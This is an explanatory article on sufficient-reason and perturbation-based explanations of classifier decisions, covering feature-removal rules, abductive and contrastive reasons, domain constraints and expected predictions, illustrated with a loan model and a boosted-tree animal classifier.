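# Sufficient-reason and perturbation-based explanations of classifier decisions

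## What is being explained, and what it means to leave a feature out

Sufficient-reason and perturbation-based explanations are two families of methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning classifier. A classifier takes a description of something (a loan applicant, a scanned digit, an email) and puts it in a class (approve or decline, 3 or 5, spam or not). The description is a list of features, such as a person's income or the brightness of one pixel. With a small model, one can often tell from the parameters what each feature does. This hardly ever works with a neural network or hundreds of decision trees voting together, but a declined applicant still wants to know what in the application led to the decision. Both families explain the decision in terms of the features of that one input.

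Sufficient-reason methods search for a small set of features that is enough to produce the decision, either for all values of the other features or, in a softer version, on average over realistic inputs. Perturbation-based methods measure how the model's output changes when it is given altered copies of the input (perturbations), so they need no access to the model's internals.

The instance, x, is the input whose classification needs explaining. The classifier f turns it into a score f(x), here between 0 and 1, and a threshold, here 0.5, turns the score into a decision. The decision carries less information than the score, since 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to approval. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) prefer to work with scores for this reason. They note in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that a doctor cares about the odds that a patient has cancer, not just about a yes or no.

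The remaining ingredient, the data distribution, lies outside the model. It is how often each combination of feature values occurs in the population on which people use the model. A classifier returns a score for any combination, including ones that never occur, and much of the disagreement between the two families is about whether those scores should count in an explanation.

### A two-feature loan model

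Take a lender whose model has two yes-or-no features. Income is 1 for an applicant with steady income and 0 otherwise. Loan is 1 for an applicant who already has a loan. The score is

f = 0.3 + 0.6·income − 0.2·loan

and the lender approves at 0.5 or more. In the population the two features mostly go together:

| Income | Loan | Share of people | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.7 | approve |
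| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.9 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.1 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.3 | decline |

The applicant has both a steady income and a loan, scores 0.7 and gets the money.

In this small model, income determines the decision, and an existing loan lowers everyone's score by 0.2. But nine in ten people with a loan also have steady income, presumably because an earlier lender required proof of it, so learning that someone has a loan raises their estimated chance of approval. Explanation methods differ in whether they reflect the loan's negative effect on the score or its positive association with approval.

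### Two kinds of answer

One way to explain why a lender approved an applicant is to name a set of features that is enough for the approval, such as a steady income. Another is to give every feature a number, perhaps positive for income and negative for the loan. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call these feature selection and feature attribution, and treat a selected set as a coarse attribution that gives each feature either a one or a zero.

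*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates the difference with two loan examples. In the first, an applicant is approved despite a short credit history. A set of features that guarantees this outcome might need six conditions, including citizenship, account age and time in employment. Without the guarantee, two conditions may be enough, on income and the debt-to-income ratio, but 2% of the applicants who match on both get the opposite decision. In the second example, the model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. From a set containing the debt ratio and the credit history, the applicant would learn which features mattered but not how they affected the rate. Assigning each feature a number shows that the low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points and the short credit history raises it by 11.

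Explanations that consist of a set of features can be strict or tolerant. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses the strict form, a subset of features that ensures the prediction does not change. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, use a tolerant form, grading a set by the probability that a random input agreeing with x on that set gets the same label as x.

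That probability depends on where the random inputs come from. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, and later Wang and colleagues, look for sets of features that are sufficient under the data distribution. Both papers contrast this with black-box perturbation, whose best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, return numbers rather than sets. They object that an altered copy of an instance may be very improbable or even impossible. Training gives some assurance about how a classifier behaves, but only on inputs like those in the training data.

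### Four rules for leaving a feature out

Each of these answers depends on comparing what the model does with a feature and what it does without it, and "without it" has no obvious meaning. The lender's formula needs a number for the loan. Nobody can leave the slot blank, and 0 is not a blank: it means that the applicant has no loan. Covert and colleagues went through 26 existing methods and found that each had to settle on some convention for removing features before it could measure anything. (The methods also differ in which output they track and in how they boil the results down to a set or a list of numbers.)

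Here k denotes the values of the kept features, r denotes whatever replaces the other features, and f(k, r) is the score of the combined input.

The simplest rule sets the missing features to a baseline b chosen in advance, so the score is f(k, b). With a baseline of zero, keeping only income means scoring a person with steady income and no loan, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Keeping only the loan gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

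Zero is a problematic baseline because its meaning depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose the lender's database records "free of debt" where it used to record "has a loan". The formula becomes 0.1 + 0.6·income + 0.2·debt-free. Every applicant scores the same as before, but keeping only income now gives 0.7, because zero now means having a loan. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give a similar example with height, weight and gender in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. For the same man and an equivalent model, gender contributes 0 to the prediction if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. Using the average as the baseline avoids this problem, but the average gender is half male and half female, a value that nobody in the data has.

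One can average over many values in place of fixing one. Marginal removal draws the missing features from the population without regard to the features kept:

Σ P(r)·f(k, r), summed over every possible r.

Half of the population has a loan, so keeping only income gives an average score of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. Half has steady income, so keeping only the loan gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. In practice, one takes rows of data, replaces the kept features' values with the instance's own and averages the scores. Chen and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to applying the baseline rule with many baselines and averaging the results. The values of several missing features can come from the same row, which preserves the dependence among those features but not their dependence on the kept ones. Cruder versions draw each missing feature's value separately, or uniformly over its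 range.

Marginal removal takes little compute and requires no model of the population. But in the second sum, it gives half of the weight to people with a loan and no steady income, when only one in ten loan holders has no steady income.

Conditional removal puts the tie back. The missing features follow the distribution they have among people who share the kept values:

Σ P(r | k)·f(k, r).

When f is a score, the literature calls this quantity the expected prediction. Wang and colleagues describe it as trying every way of filling in the missing features and weighting each prediction by the probability of that filling. Nine in ten people with steady income have a loan, so keeping only income gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. Nine in ten people with a loan have steady income, so keeping only the loan gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. Keeping no features leaves nothing to condition on,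 and both averages equal the mean score of the whole population, 0.5.

An expected prediction depends on both the model and the population, so it cannot be computed from the classifier alone. Khosravi and colleagues show this with two different populations and a single logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. In both populations, the model's score for every complete input is exactly the probability of the positive class. With no features known, the expected prediction is 0.5 in one population and 0.36 in the other.

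The population is hard to estimate. Averaging over the rows of data that match the kept values soon fails because too few rows match. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which may well belong only to the instance being explained. One then has to fit a model of the population, or train a second model to imitate the classifier when features are missing, and any error in that extra model affects the explanation. Even with a perfect description of the population, the average may be infeasible to compute. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in all cases) even for a very simple pair of models, a logistic regression classifier and a naive Bayes population, in which the features are independent of each other within each class. The computation becomes easy when the naive Bayes model agrees with the regression on every complete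 input.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats all three rules so far as averaging the prediction over some distribution for the missing values. A baseline is a distribution with all its weight on one point. Marginal and conditional removal are the same when the features are independent, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that they are otherwise different quantities. Which one to use is still disputed. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), marginal draws force the model to extrapolate to unrealistic combinations of features, while conditional draws change the question being asked.

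The fourth rule does no averaging. It lets the missing features take every value they could have and records the whole range of scores,

from the minimum of f(k, r) to the maximum of f(k, r), over every possible r.

Keeping only income gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9, and keeping only the loan gives 0.1 to 0.7. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a set of features as a sufficient reason when fixing them at the instance's values keeps the decision the same for every setting of the other features. Many authors also require that no feature in the set be superfluous. Income is a sufficient reason because its whole range lies above the 0.5 threshold, but the loan is not, because its range crosses the threshold. The definition doesn't depend on how often a combination of values occurs, so the loan would be ruled out whether a million applicants had a loan and no steady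 income, or only one, or none.

Side by side, the values are:

| Features kept | Baseline 0 | Marginal | Conditional | Every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and loan | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Income only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Loan only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Income alone is enough for approval in every column. Whether the loan alone is enough depends on the rule, since its value is below 0.5 with a zero baseline and with marginal draws but above 0.5 with conditional draws. Compared with knowing nothing, knowing the loan lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.4 in one column and raises it from 0.5 to 0.64 in the next.

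The model is the same in every column, and both figures are correct. People with loans score 0.64 on average because most of them have steady income. The formula yields 0.4 when the link between loans and income is removed. But an applicant who hears that "the existing loan was enough, on average" will probably conclude that having a loan helped, even though the formula subtracted 0.2 for it.

### Filling in the mean and averaging the score

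A popular shortcut for the averages is to replace each missing feature with its mean and compute the score once. For the loan model, this gives the exact averages. When only the loan is kept, the mean income of 0.5 gives a score of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is the marginal figure. The mean income among loan holders is 0.9, which gives 0.3 + 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.64, the conditional figure. This works because the score is a linear function of income, so the score at the mean income equals the mean score.

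Covert and colleagues separate the two assumptions behind the usual version, which fills in population means. The first is that the features are independent, which justifies replacing P(r | k) with P(r) in the conditional average. The second is that the model is linear, which justifies then replacing the average of the scores with the score of the average. They add that the two assumptions rarely hold together in practice, especially for the complex models that people want explained.

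The second step goes wrong even in the loan example if we look at the decision, which changes at a score of 0.5, instead of the score itself. If we keep the loan fixed and draw income from its marginal distribution, half of the copies score 0.7 and are approved, and half score 0.1 and are declined, so the approval rate is one half. Mean filling scores one imaginary person with half a steady income at 0.4, and that person is declined, so the approval rate is zero.

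With a smooth curve the error is smaller but has a consistent direction. Suppose the weighted sum in a logistic regression is 1 if the missing feature is 0 and 5 if it is 1, and both values are equally likely. The two scores are 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86. Mean filling puts the weighted sum at 3 and the score at 0.95. The S-curve flattens as it nears 1, so raising the sum from 3 to 5 changes the score less than lowering it from 3 to 1. Khosravi and colleagues use this fact, an instance of Jensen's inequality, to show that mean filling overstates the expected prediction whenever every way of filling the gaps gives a positive classification, and understates it whenever every way gives a negative one. The classifier therefore looks more certain than it is in both cases, even if the features are independent.

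They also measured the difference on real data by training logistic regressions on five datasets, deleting features at random from the test inputs, and using cross entropy to compare the resulting predictions with those on complete inputs (lower is closer). Their method fits a naive Bayes population that agrees with the regression and computes expected predictions from it. With 80% of the features gone, mean filling scored 52.6 on the Adult dataset against 46.6 for expected predictions, and 30.5 against 25.8 on CovType. On a set of DNA sequences, mean filling had the lower cross entropy, 92.3 against 94.0, but expected predictions gave more accurate classifications (a weighted F1 score of 59.1 against 45.7).

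We cannot tell from this test how much of the gain comes from averaging scores properly, because its mean filling also ignored what the observed features revealed about the missing ones. The comparison therefore does not separate the two steps that Covert and colleagues distinguish.

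## Feature sets that fix the decision for every possible input

Sufficient reasons have a short formal definition. Let d(z) be the decision on an input z, and let S be a set of features. S guarantees the decision on the instance x if

d(z) = d(x) for every combination of feature values z that agrees with x on S.

A set of features S is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision and no proper subset of S does. For the loan applicant, the only sufficient reason is {income}.

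The idea has gone by several names. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, trace it to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who introduced it in 2018 as the PI explanation. PI stands for prime implicant, a set of conditions that guarantees a formula is true but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. Shih and colleagues translated the whole classifier into a logical diagram that represents all of its prime implicants. In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead computed reasons for one instance at a time and called them abductive explanations. Abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the decision, to hypotheses that would entail it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) then showed how to combine all the sufficient reasons for a decision into a single, condensed formula, the complete reason.

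### Deleting features one at a time

Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, explain why we can show that a feature set S has no spare features without checking all its subsets, which number more than a million for twenty features. If S guarantees a decision, adding features to S cannot undo the guarantee. It is therefore enough to remove each feature from S on its own and confirm that the guarantee fails each time. Any smaller subset lies inside one of the resulting sets, so it fails too.

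The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and goes through the features once. It frees each feature in turn and checks whether the decision can now change. If so, it fixes the feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

Most of the work goes into checking whether a feature set fixes the decision. One writes the model as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and adds the requirement that an input agree with x on the fixed features but get a different decision. A solver then either finds such an input, which is a counterexample, or proves that there is none. The proof guarantees the decision for every input that agrees with x on the fixed features, including those that no sampling scheme would have drawn. Writing the constraints requires the model's parameters, so black-box access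 is not enough.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) work through an example with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their toy model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one feature per tree, and predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Feature tested | Score if present | Score if absent | Bear's score |
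|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | 0.3615 |
| Reptile | venom | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | −0.0445 |

The model labels the bear a mammal. The algorithm frees feathers first. A feathered bear would score 0.2853 as a bird, which is below its mammal score of 0.3615, so feathers stay free. Next it frees milk. Without milk the mammal score drops to −0.0537, and the solver can return a feathered animal that gives no milk, which the model labels a bird. So the algorithm fixes milk again. It then frees backbone, venom, fins, six legs and tail, and none of them can raise the score of its class above 0.1946. The result is {milk}, which means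 the model labels any animal that gives milk a mammal. Hair, which many people would mention first, cannot be part of the reason because no tree tests it.

### Several reasons for one decision

The decision about the bear has only one sufficient reason, but many decisions have more. Darwiche and Ji describe an admissions model that rejects an applicant with an SAT score below 1450, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. Two sets of features each guarantee the rejection: {essay, interview} and {SAT score, grades, interview}.

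The deletion algorithm can return either set, depending on the order in which it frees the features. If it frees the essay first, it must keep the other three features. If it frees the SAT score first, it can also free the grades, which leaves two features. Both results are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would leave a set that no longer fixes the decision. Only {essay, interview} is also cardinality-minimal, meaning that no smaller set fixes the decision.

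Smallest reasons are much harder to find than subset-minimal ones. For a decision tree, each check in the deletion algorithm is fast, so finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time, but finding a smallest reason is NP-hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, in which Bassan and colleagues collect these results, credits Barceló and colleagues (2020) with the NP-hardness proof. For a neural network, a single check is itself NP-hard, and finding a smallest reason also requires searching for a small enough set of features, say at most five, whose values fix the decision for every input that shares them. This puts the problem in a harder class, called Σ₂ᵖ, and known methods may need exponentially many checks.

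Ignatiev and colleagues compared subset-minimal and smallest reasons on realistic boosted trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of at most three. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, subset-minimal reasons had 9.0 features on average and smallest reasons had 6.3, or 30% fewer, but the average time per instance rose from about 8 seconds to 63. On Adult, a census dataset with 12 features, the average sizes were closer, at 4.2 and 3.9, and both kinds of reason took less than two seconds to find.

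Even a smallest reason can leave out something that matters. Another example in Darwiche and Ji is Luna, whom a university's model admits. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. Four sets of three features each guarantee her admission:

- exam, grades, hometown
- exam, work experience, hometown
- exam, previous application, hometown
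- grades, work experience, hometown

All four sufficient reasons include Luna's hometown. The model would reject her if she came from a poor hometown, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased. Someone who saw only the first reason could not tell that the decision requires the hometown but not the grades. Listing every reason would solve this, but the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

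### Contrastive reasons

A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. Formally, a set C can alter the decision if

d(z) ≠ d(x) for some z that agrees with x on every feature outside C,

and C is a contrastive reason if no proper subset of it can do the same. Luna's admission has four: {hometown}, {exam, grades}, {exam, work experience} and {grades, work experience, previous application}.

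Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If the two had no feature in common, one could change the contrastive features while keeping the sufficient ones, and the decision would both change and stay the same. A set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is called a hitting set of the contrastive reasons. Béjar and colleagues state that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and that the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

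Luna's case is small enough to work out by hand. Every hitting set must contain the hometown, which is a contrastive reason by itself. If the hitting set also contains the exam, it hits both pairs and needs only one feature from the last set, which gives three sufficient reasons. If it does not contain the exam, it must contain grades to hit one pair and work experience to hit the other. These two also hit the last set, which gives the fourth sufficient reason. Applying the same procedure to the four sufficient reasons returns the contrastive ones.

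Computing sufficient reasons from contrastive reasons is useful because contrastive reasons are often easier to compute. Darwiche and Ji show that a decision made by a decision tree has at most as many contrastive reasons as the tree has leaves with a different label. Finding a smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time for a decision tree and is NP-hard for a neural network. In both cases, finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder. Finding a smallest hitting set for a full list of contrastive reasons can still be slow.

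When features have more than two values, a contrastive reason does not specify what the new values should be. For example, the applicant with the failed essay has the contrastive reason {grades, essay}. Changing these to high grades and a passed essay would get this person admitted, but changing them to low grades and a passed essay would not.

### Long reasons and impossible inputs

The bear needed one feature, but a pit viper, which the same model labels a reptile, needs six of the seven. In the reason that Ignatiev and colleagues give, it has no feathers, no milk, no fins, a backbone, a tail and some number of legs other than six. Venom is missing from the list even though it is the only feature that the reptile tree tests. Without venom the reptile score falls to −0.0445, which still beats every other class as long as the other six features stay put. (A second sufficient reason has venom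 in place of the tail.)

The list is long because the reptile score is never high, so the reason must rule out every class that could overtake it. Some of the inputs it rules out are vertebrates with six legs, which do not exist. The main objection to sufficient reasons is that a guarantee over all combinations of values must also hold for absurd ones, which requires extra features. Bassan and colleagues report the common criticism that such reasons become too large to be informative. One response is to require only that the decision hold with high probability. Another is to keep the strict guarantee but restrict it to inputs that can occur.

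In the restricted definition, z ranges only over combinations of values that satisfy a given set of constraints. If one constraint is that no animal with a backbone has six legs, the solver can drop the condition on legs from the pit viper's reason, leaving five features. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. In practice, one runs the same algorithms on the formula "if the constraints hold, the decision is positive" instead of "the decision is positive". Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a constrained one, so adding constraints never makes the shortest reason longer.

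The formula needs the "if" because the alternative that Gorji and Rubin also consider, "the constraints hold and the decision is positive", counts impossible inputs as negative. A reason must then also prove that the input is possible, which takes more features.

Gorji and Rubin give the example of a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury. Several of its variables, such as age group, are categories, and the model encodes each category as a separate yes-or-no feature. Without constraints, a sufficient reason must also hold for impossible patients who belong to two age groups at once. For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions and the sufficient reason had four. Adding the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one category per variable reduced the reason to three. With the conjunctive formula, this patient's reason would have had to include every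 feature in the model. After excluding all instances with a reason of one or two features, Gorji and Rubin found that 44% of the rest needed five features without the constraints and 7% with them.

These constraints follow from how the data are coded, but most knowledge about what can occur has to come from somewhere else. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learn it from the training data, by searching for rules without exceptions, such as "a husband is married". They found about 2,000 rules per dataset, with an average accuracy above 99% on held-out data. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient reason, in features, with and without these rules:

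| Dataset | Model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 |
| Adult | binarized neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | boosted trees | 3.91 | 3.09 |
| Lending | boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 |

Long reasons become much shorter, but relying on the rules weakens the guarantee. A rule without exceptions in the training data may have exceptions elsewhere, and the guarantee does not cover inputs that break it. Yu and colleagues also compute which rules a given reason relies on, so that a person can check those rules and object to them.

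Constraints instead tend to make contrastive reasons longer. For boosted trees on Adult, the average size of the smallest contrastive reason rose from 1.10 to 2.13. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship entry is "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" flips the prediction, but a married man outside any family contradicts a rule in the data, so the relationship entry has to change too. The longer reason, which includes both entries, is therefore more useful here.

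Constraints can also produce sufficient reasons that are logically correct but strange. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise tic-tac-toe boards on which X has three in a row. When they added the rules of play as constraints, one sufficient reason for a winning board included no X squares, only three particular empty squares and an O in a corner.

The loan model has the same problem. Suppose that earlier lenders were strict, so everyone with a loan has steady income. If we add this as a constraint, {loan} becomes a sufficient reason for approval because everyone with steady income is above the threshold, even though the formula subtracts 0.2 for the loan. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and construct a case in which a single constraint creates exponentially many of them.

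Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing reasons by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which each applies. {loan} covers only applicants with both a loan and steady income. {income} covers these applicants and also those with steady income and no loan, so it is more general and {loan} is dropped. This gives the right answer for the loan model, but Cooper and Amgoud show that finding a reason by coverage is much harder computationally. Checking coverage only on a sample of inputs takes less computation, but it loses a property that keeps the reasons for different instances coherent with each other.

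### How far exact computation reaches

For a neural network, each check in the deletion algorithm is a verification problem, which means proving that no input within some region gets a different label. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, speed up these checks for ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Their guarantee covers the full range of every feature.

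Before calling the solver, the method computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. If these intervals prove that the label cannot change, the feature can be dropped from the explanation without a solver call. The intervals are often too wide for this because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be at their maximum, but their intervals allow it. When the intervals are inconclusive, the method calls the solver, and the narrower bounds simplify the solver's constraints. This cut explanation time by up to 89.26%, with the largest reductions on larger networks. The resulting reasons are subset-minimal, so a shorter reason may still exist.

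Smallest reasons are within reach for a more restricted type of network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs,

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The loan model has this form too, with straight lines in place of networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use the fact that each feature can lower the score only through its own term. Suppose the score is 1.0 above the threshold, and freeing each of four features could lower it by up to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three could lower the score by 0.9 in total, which keeps it above the threshold and leaves a reason with one feature. If a deletion run frees the last feature first, freeing any other could take the score below the threshold, so the run ends with a reason of three features.

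The method therefore sorts the features by how far each could lower the score and frees as many as possible from the low end. Finding the exact lowest value of even a small network is hard, so a verifier only narrows each value down until the order is clear. A binary search then finds the cut-off in the sorted list, which takes a number of checks on the full model that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Average sizes and times per instance were:

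| Dataset | Smallest reason | Deletion in listed order | Deletion ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home credit lines) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On HELOC, the method was slower than plain deletion but produced reasons about a third as long. Replacing each verification with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on Credit to 5 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting sets passed verification.

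"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning in these experiments than in the zoo example. The free features vary only within a fixed distance of the instance, so the reason can omit a feature even though a large change in it would reverse the decision. Reducing this distance makes the reasons shorter and the checks easier, which must account for some of the good results.

Additive models also cannot represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only at low incomes. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing terms to depend on several features at once makes finding a smallest reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even with a fixed cap on the number of features per term.

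They offer two ways around this. The first is to train models in which the interacting features form small separate blocks, and to treat each block much as the additive method treats a single feature. In tests with pairwise interactions, again only within a neighbourhood of the instance, this gave shorter reasons than deletion on all nine datasets. On HELOC, the reasons contained 21% of the features on average and took 710 seconds, compared with 55% and 2,991 seconds for deletion in listed order. The method was slower than deletion on California Housing, taking 50 seconds compared with 10.

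The other way allows any pattern of interaction but demands a stricter guarantee. The decision must hold even for contradictory inputs, in which a feature has different values in different terms. Suppose feature 2 appears in two terms, which are −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the decision stays the same. Under the stricter guarantee, however, the feature can be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives −4, so the method has to keep it fixed. This guarantee makes the terms independent and the search manageable. The reasons are still valid in the ordinary sense, but they were shorter on average than those from both versions of deletion on only four of the nine datasets.

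Larger blocks remain difficult. Refaeli and colleagues trained three models on a bike-rental dataset, with interactions among at most two, three and four features and blocks of up to four, five and six features, respectively. Their accuracies were 0.916, 0.918 and 0.930. The method found a smallest reason for every instance with the first two models but had much more trouble with the third.

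## Supporting and opposing features under the data distribution

A sufficient reason does not show the applicant which features counted against the decision. The method of Khosravi and colleagues first divides the instance's features into supporting and opposing ones, then looks for a small set that is enough for the decision. It averages over the data distribution instead of requiring the set to guarantee the decision.

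Their work is mainly about missing values, and explanations were a by-product. If a classifier takes twenty test results as input but a patient has had only twelve of the tests, the natural output is the expected prediction given those twelve results. An explanation can use the same calculation if we treat every feature outside the explanation as missing.

### Removing one feature at a time

Let E(K) be the expected prediction when only the features in K are known. For a positive decision, where f(x) is at least 0.5, feature i is

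- supporting if E(x without i) ≤ f(x),
- opposing if E(x without i) > f(x).

For a negative decision the test reverses: a feature supports the decision if removing it raises the expected prediction, and opposes it otherwise.

The approved loan applicant scores 0.7. If the lender knows only about the loan, the expected prediction falls to 0.64, so income supports the approval. If the lender knows only the income, the expected prediction rises to 0.72, so the loan opposes the approval. Both signs match the lender's formula, even though loan holders have a higher average score than the whole population.

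The match is no accident. Let q be the probability, given all the other features, that a yes-or-no feature has the value it has in x, and let x′ be the instance with that value flipped. Then

E(x without i) − f(x) = (1 − q)·(f(x′) − f(x)).

Since 1 − q is never negative, the sign depends only on whether flipping the feature would raise or lower the score. The population determines the size of the change but cannot turn a supporting feature into an opposing one.

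When a feature has three or more possible values, the data distribution can determine whether a given value supports or opposes a decision. Suppose an applicant with a mortgage scores 0.6 for approval, but would score 0.4 as a tenant and 0.9 as an outright owner. If a large majority of otherwise similar people rent, the average score without the housing feature is below 0.6, so the mortgage supports approval. If most of them own outright, the average is above 0.6, so the mortgage opposes it.

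The definition also counts ties as supporting a positive decision and opposing a negative one. Ties occur when the other features already reveal a feature's value. If the lender's database records income twice, and the formula adds 0.3 for each copy instead of 0.6 for one, removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains. For an applicant with a loan and no steady income, who scores 0.1, both copies therefore count as opposing the rejection, even though the lack of steady income caused it. A third category for ties would fix this.

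Removing a feature to see whether it supports or opposes a class is an older idea. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) builds on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko that compares the odds of a class with and without a feature. The feature is evidence for the class if removing it lowers the odds, and evidence against the class if removing it raises them. In a photo that a network labelled a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for the label and parts of its body were evidence against it, probably because those parts supported the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

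The 2008 method drew the missing values from their marginal distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues drew them conditionally on the surrounding pixels, which lowered the scores of pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The factor 1 − q in the formula above has the same effect, so a feature that is easy to guess from the rest has little influence when removed, however much the model relies on it. Zintgraf and colleagues also found that the signs were hard to interpret when they removed single pixels, so they removed patches of 10 by 10.

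### The smallest set that is enough on average

The second definition keeps every opposing feature in place and adds back as few supporting features as possible. If x₋ is the set of opposing features, a sufficient explanation is a smallest set e of supporting features for which

E(e together with x₋) is on the same side of 0.5 as f(x).

Such a set always exists, since adding back all the supporting features restores the whole instance. Keeping the opposing features makes the test harder to pass, because the chosen features have to produce the decision on average despite them.

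For the loan applicant, the only opposing feature is the loan. When only the loan is fixed, the expected prediction is 0.64, which is already enough for approval, so the sufficient explanation is the empty set.

If income and loans were instead independent, with half of the population still having each, income would still support the approval and the loan would still oppose it. But the loan alone would give an expected prediction of 0.4, which means rejection, so the lender would have to add income back. The sufficient explanation would be {income}. The two cases have the same applicant and formula and differ only in the population.

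The empty set follows from the definition, but it is a poor answer to an applicant who asks why the lender approved the application. The figure of 0.64 already includes most of the benefit of the income that the explanation leaves out. The model would have rejected the same person without steady income, yet an empty explanation suggests that approval required nothing in the applicant's favour.

A sufficient explanation also applies to fewer people than its length suggests. As a sufficient reason, {income} covers everyone with steady income, but as a sufficient explanation in the independent population, it covers only those who also share the opposing features, here the loan. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the opposing pixels may far outnumber those in the explanation, and a reader who sees only the explanation does not know which other pixels the calculation held fixed.

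### Why the average is hard to compute

The expected prediction is an average of two scores when one yes-or-no feature is unknown, and of 2¹⁰⁰ scores when a hundred are. Khosravi and colleagues show that no general shortcut exists, even if either the classifier or the population is as simple as possible.

If a classifier returns 1 when its input satisfies a logical formula and 0 otherwise, and all inputs are equally likely, its average score is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. Computing the average therefore amounts to counting the formula's solutions. Problems at least as hard as this kind of counting are called #P-hard. Even if the classifier only returns the value of one binary feature, its average is #P-hard to compute when the population model is a general network of dependent variables, because the average is the probability that the feature is 1.

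As noted earlier, computing the average score of a logistic regression over a naive Bayes population is NP-hard, even though this pair looks much simpler. The proof multiplies all the regression's weights by a large number, which turns the S-curve into a step and pushes every score towards 0 or 1. The average score then approaches the share of the population that gets a positive decision, which earlier work had shown is NP-hard to compute.

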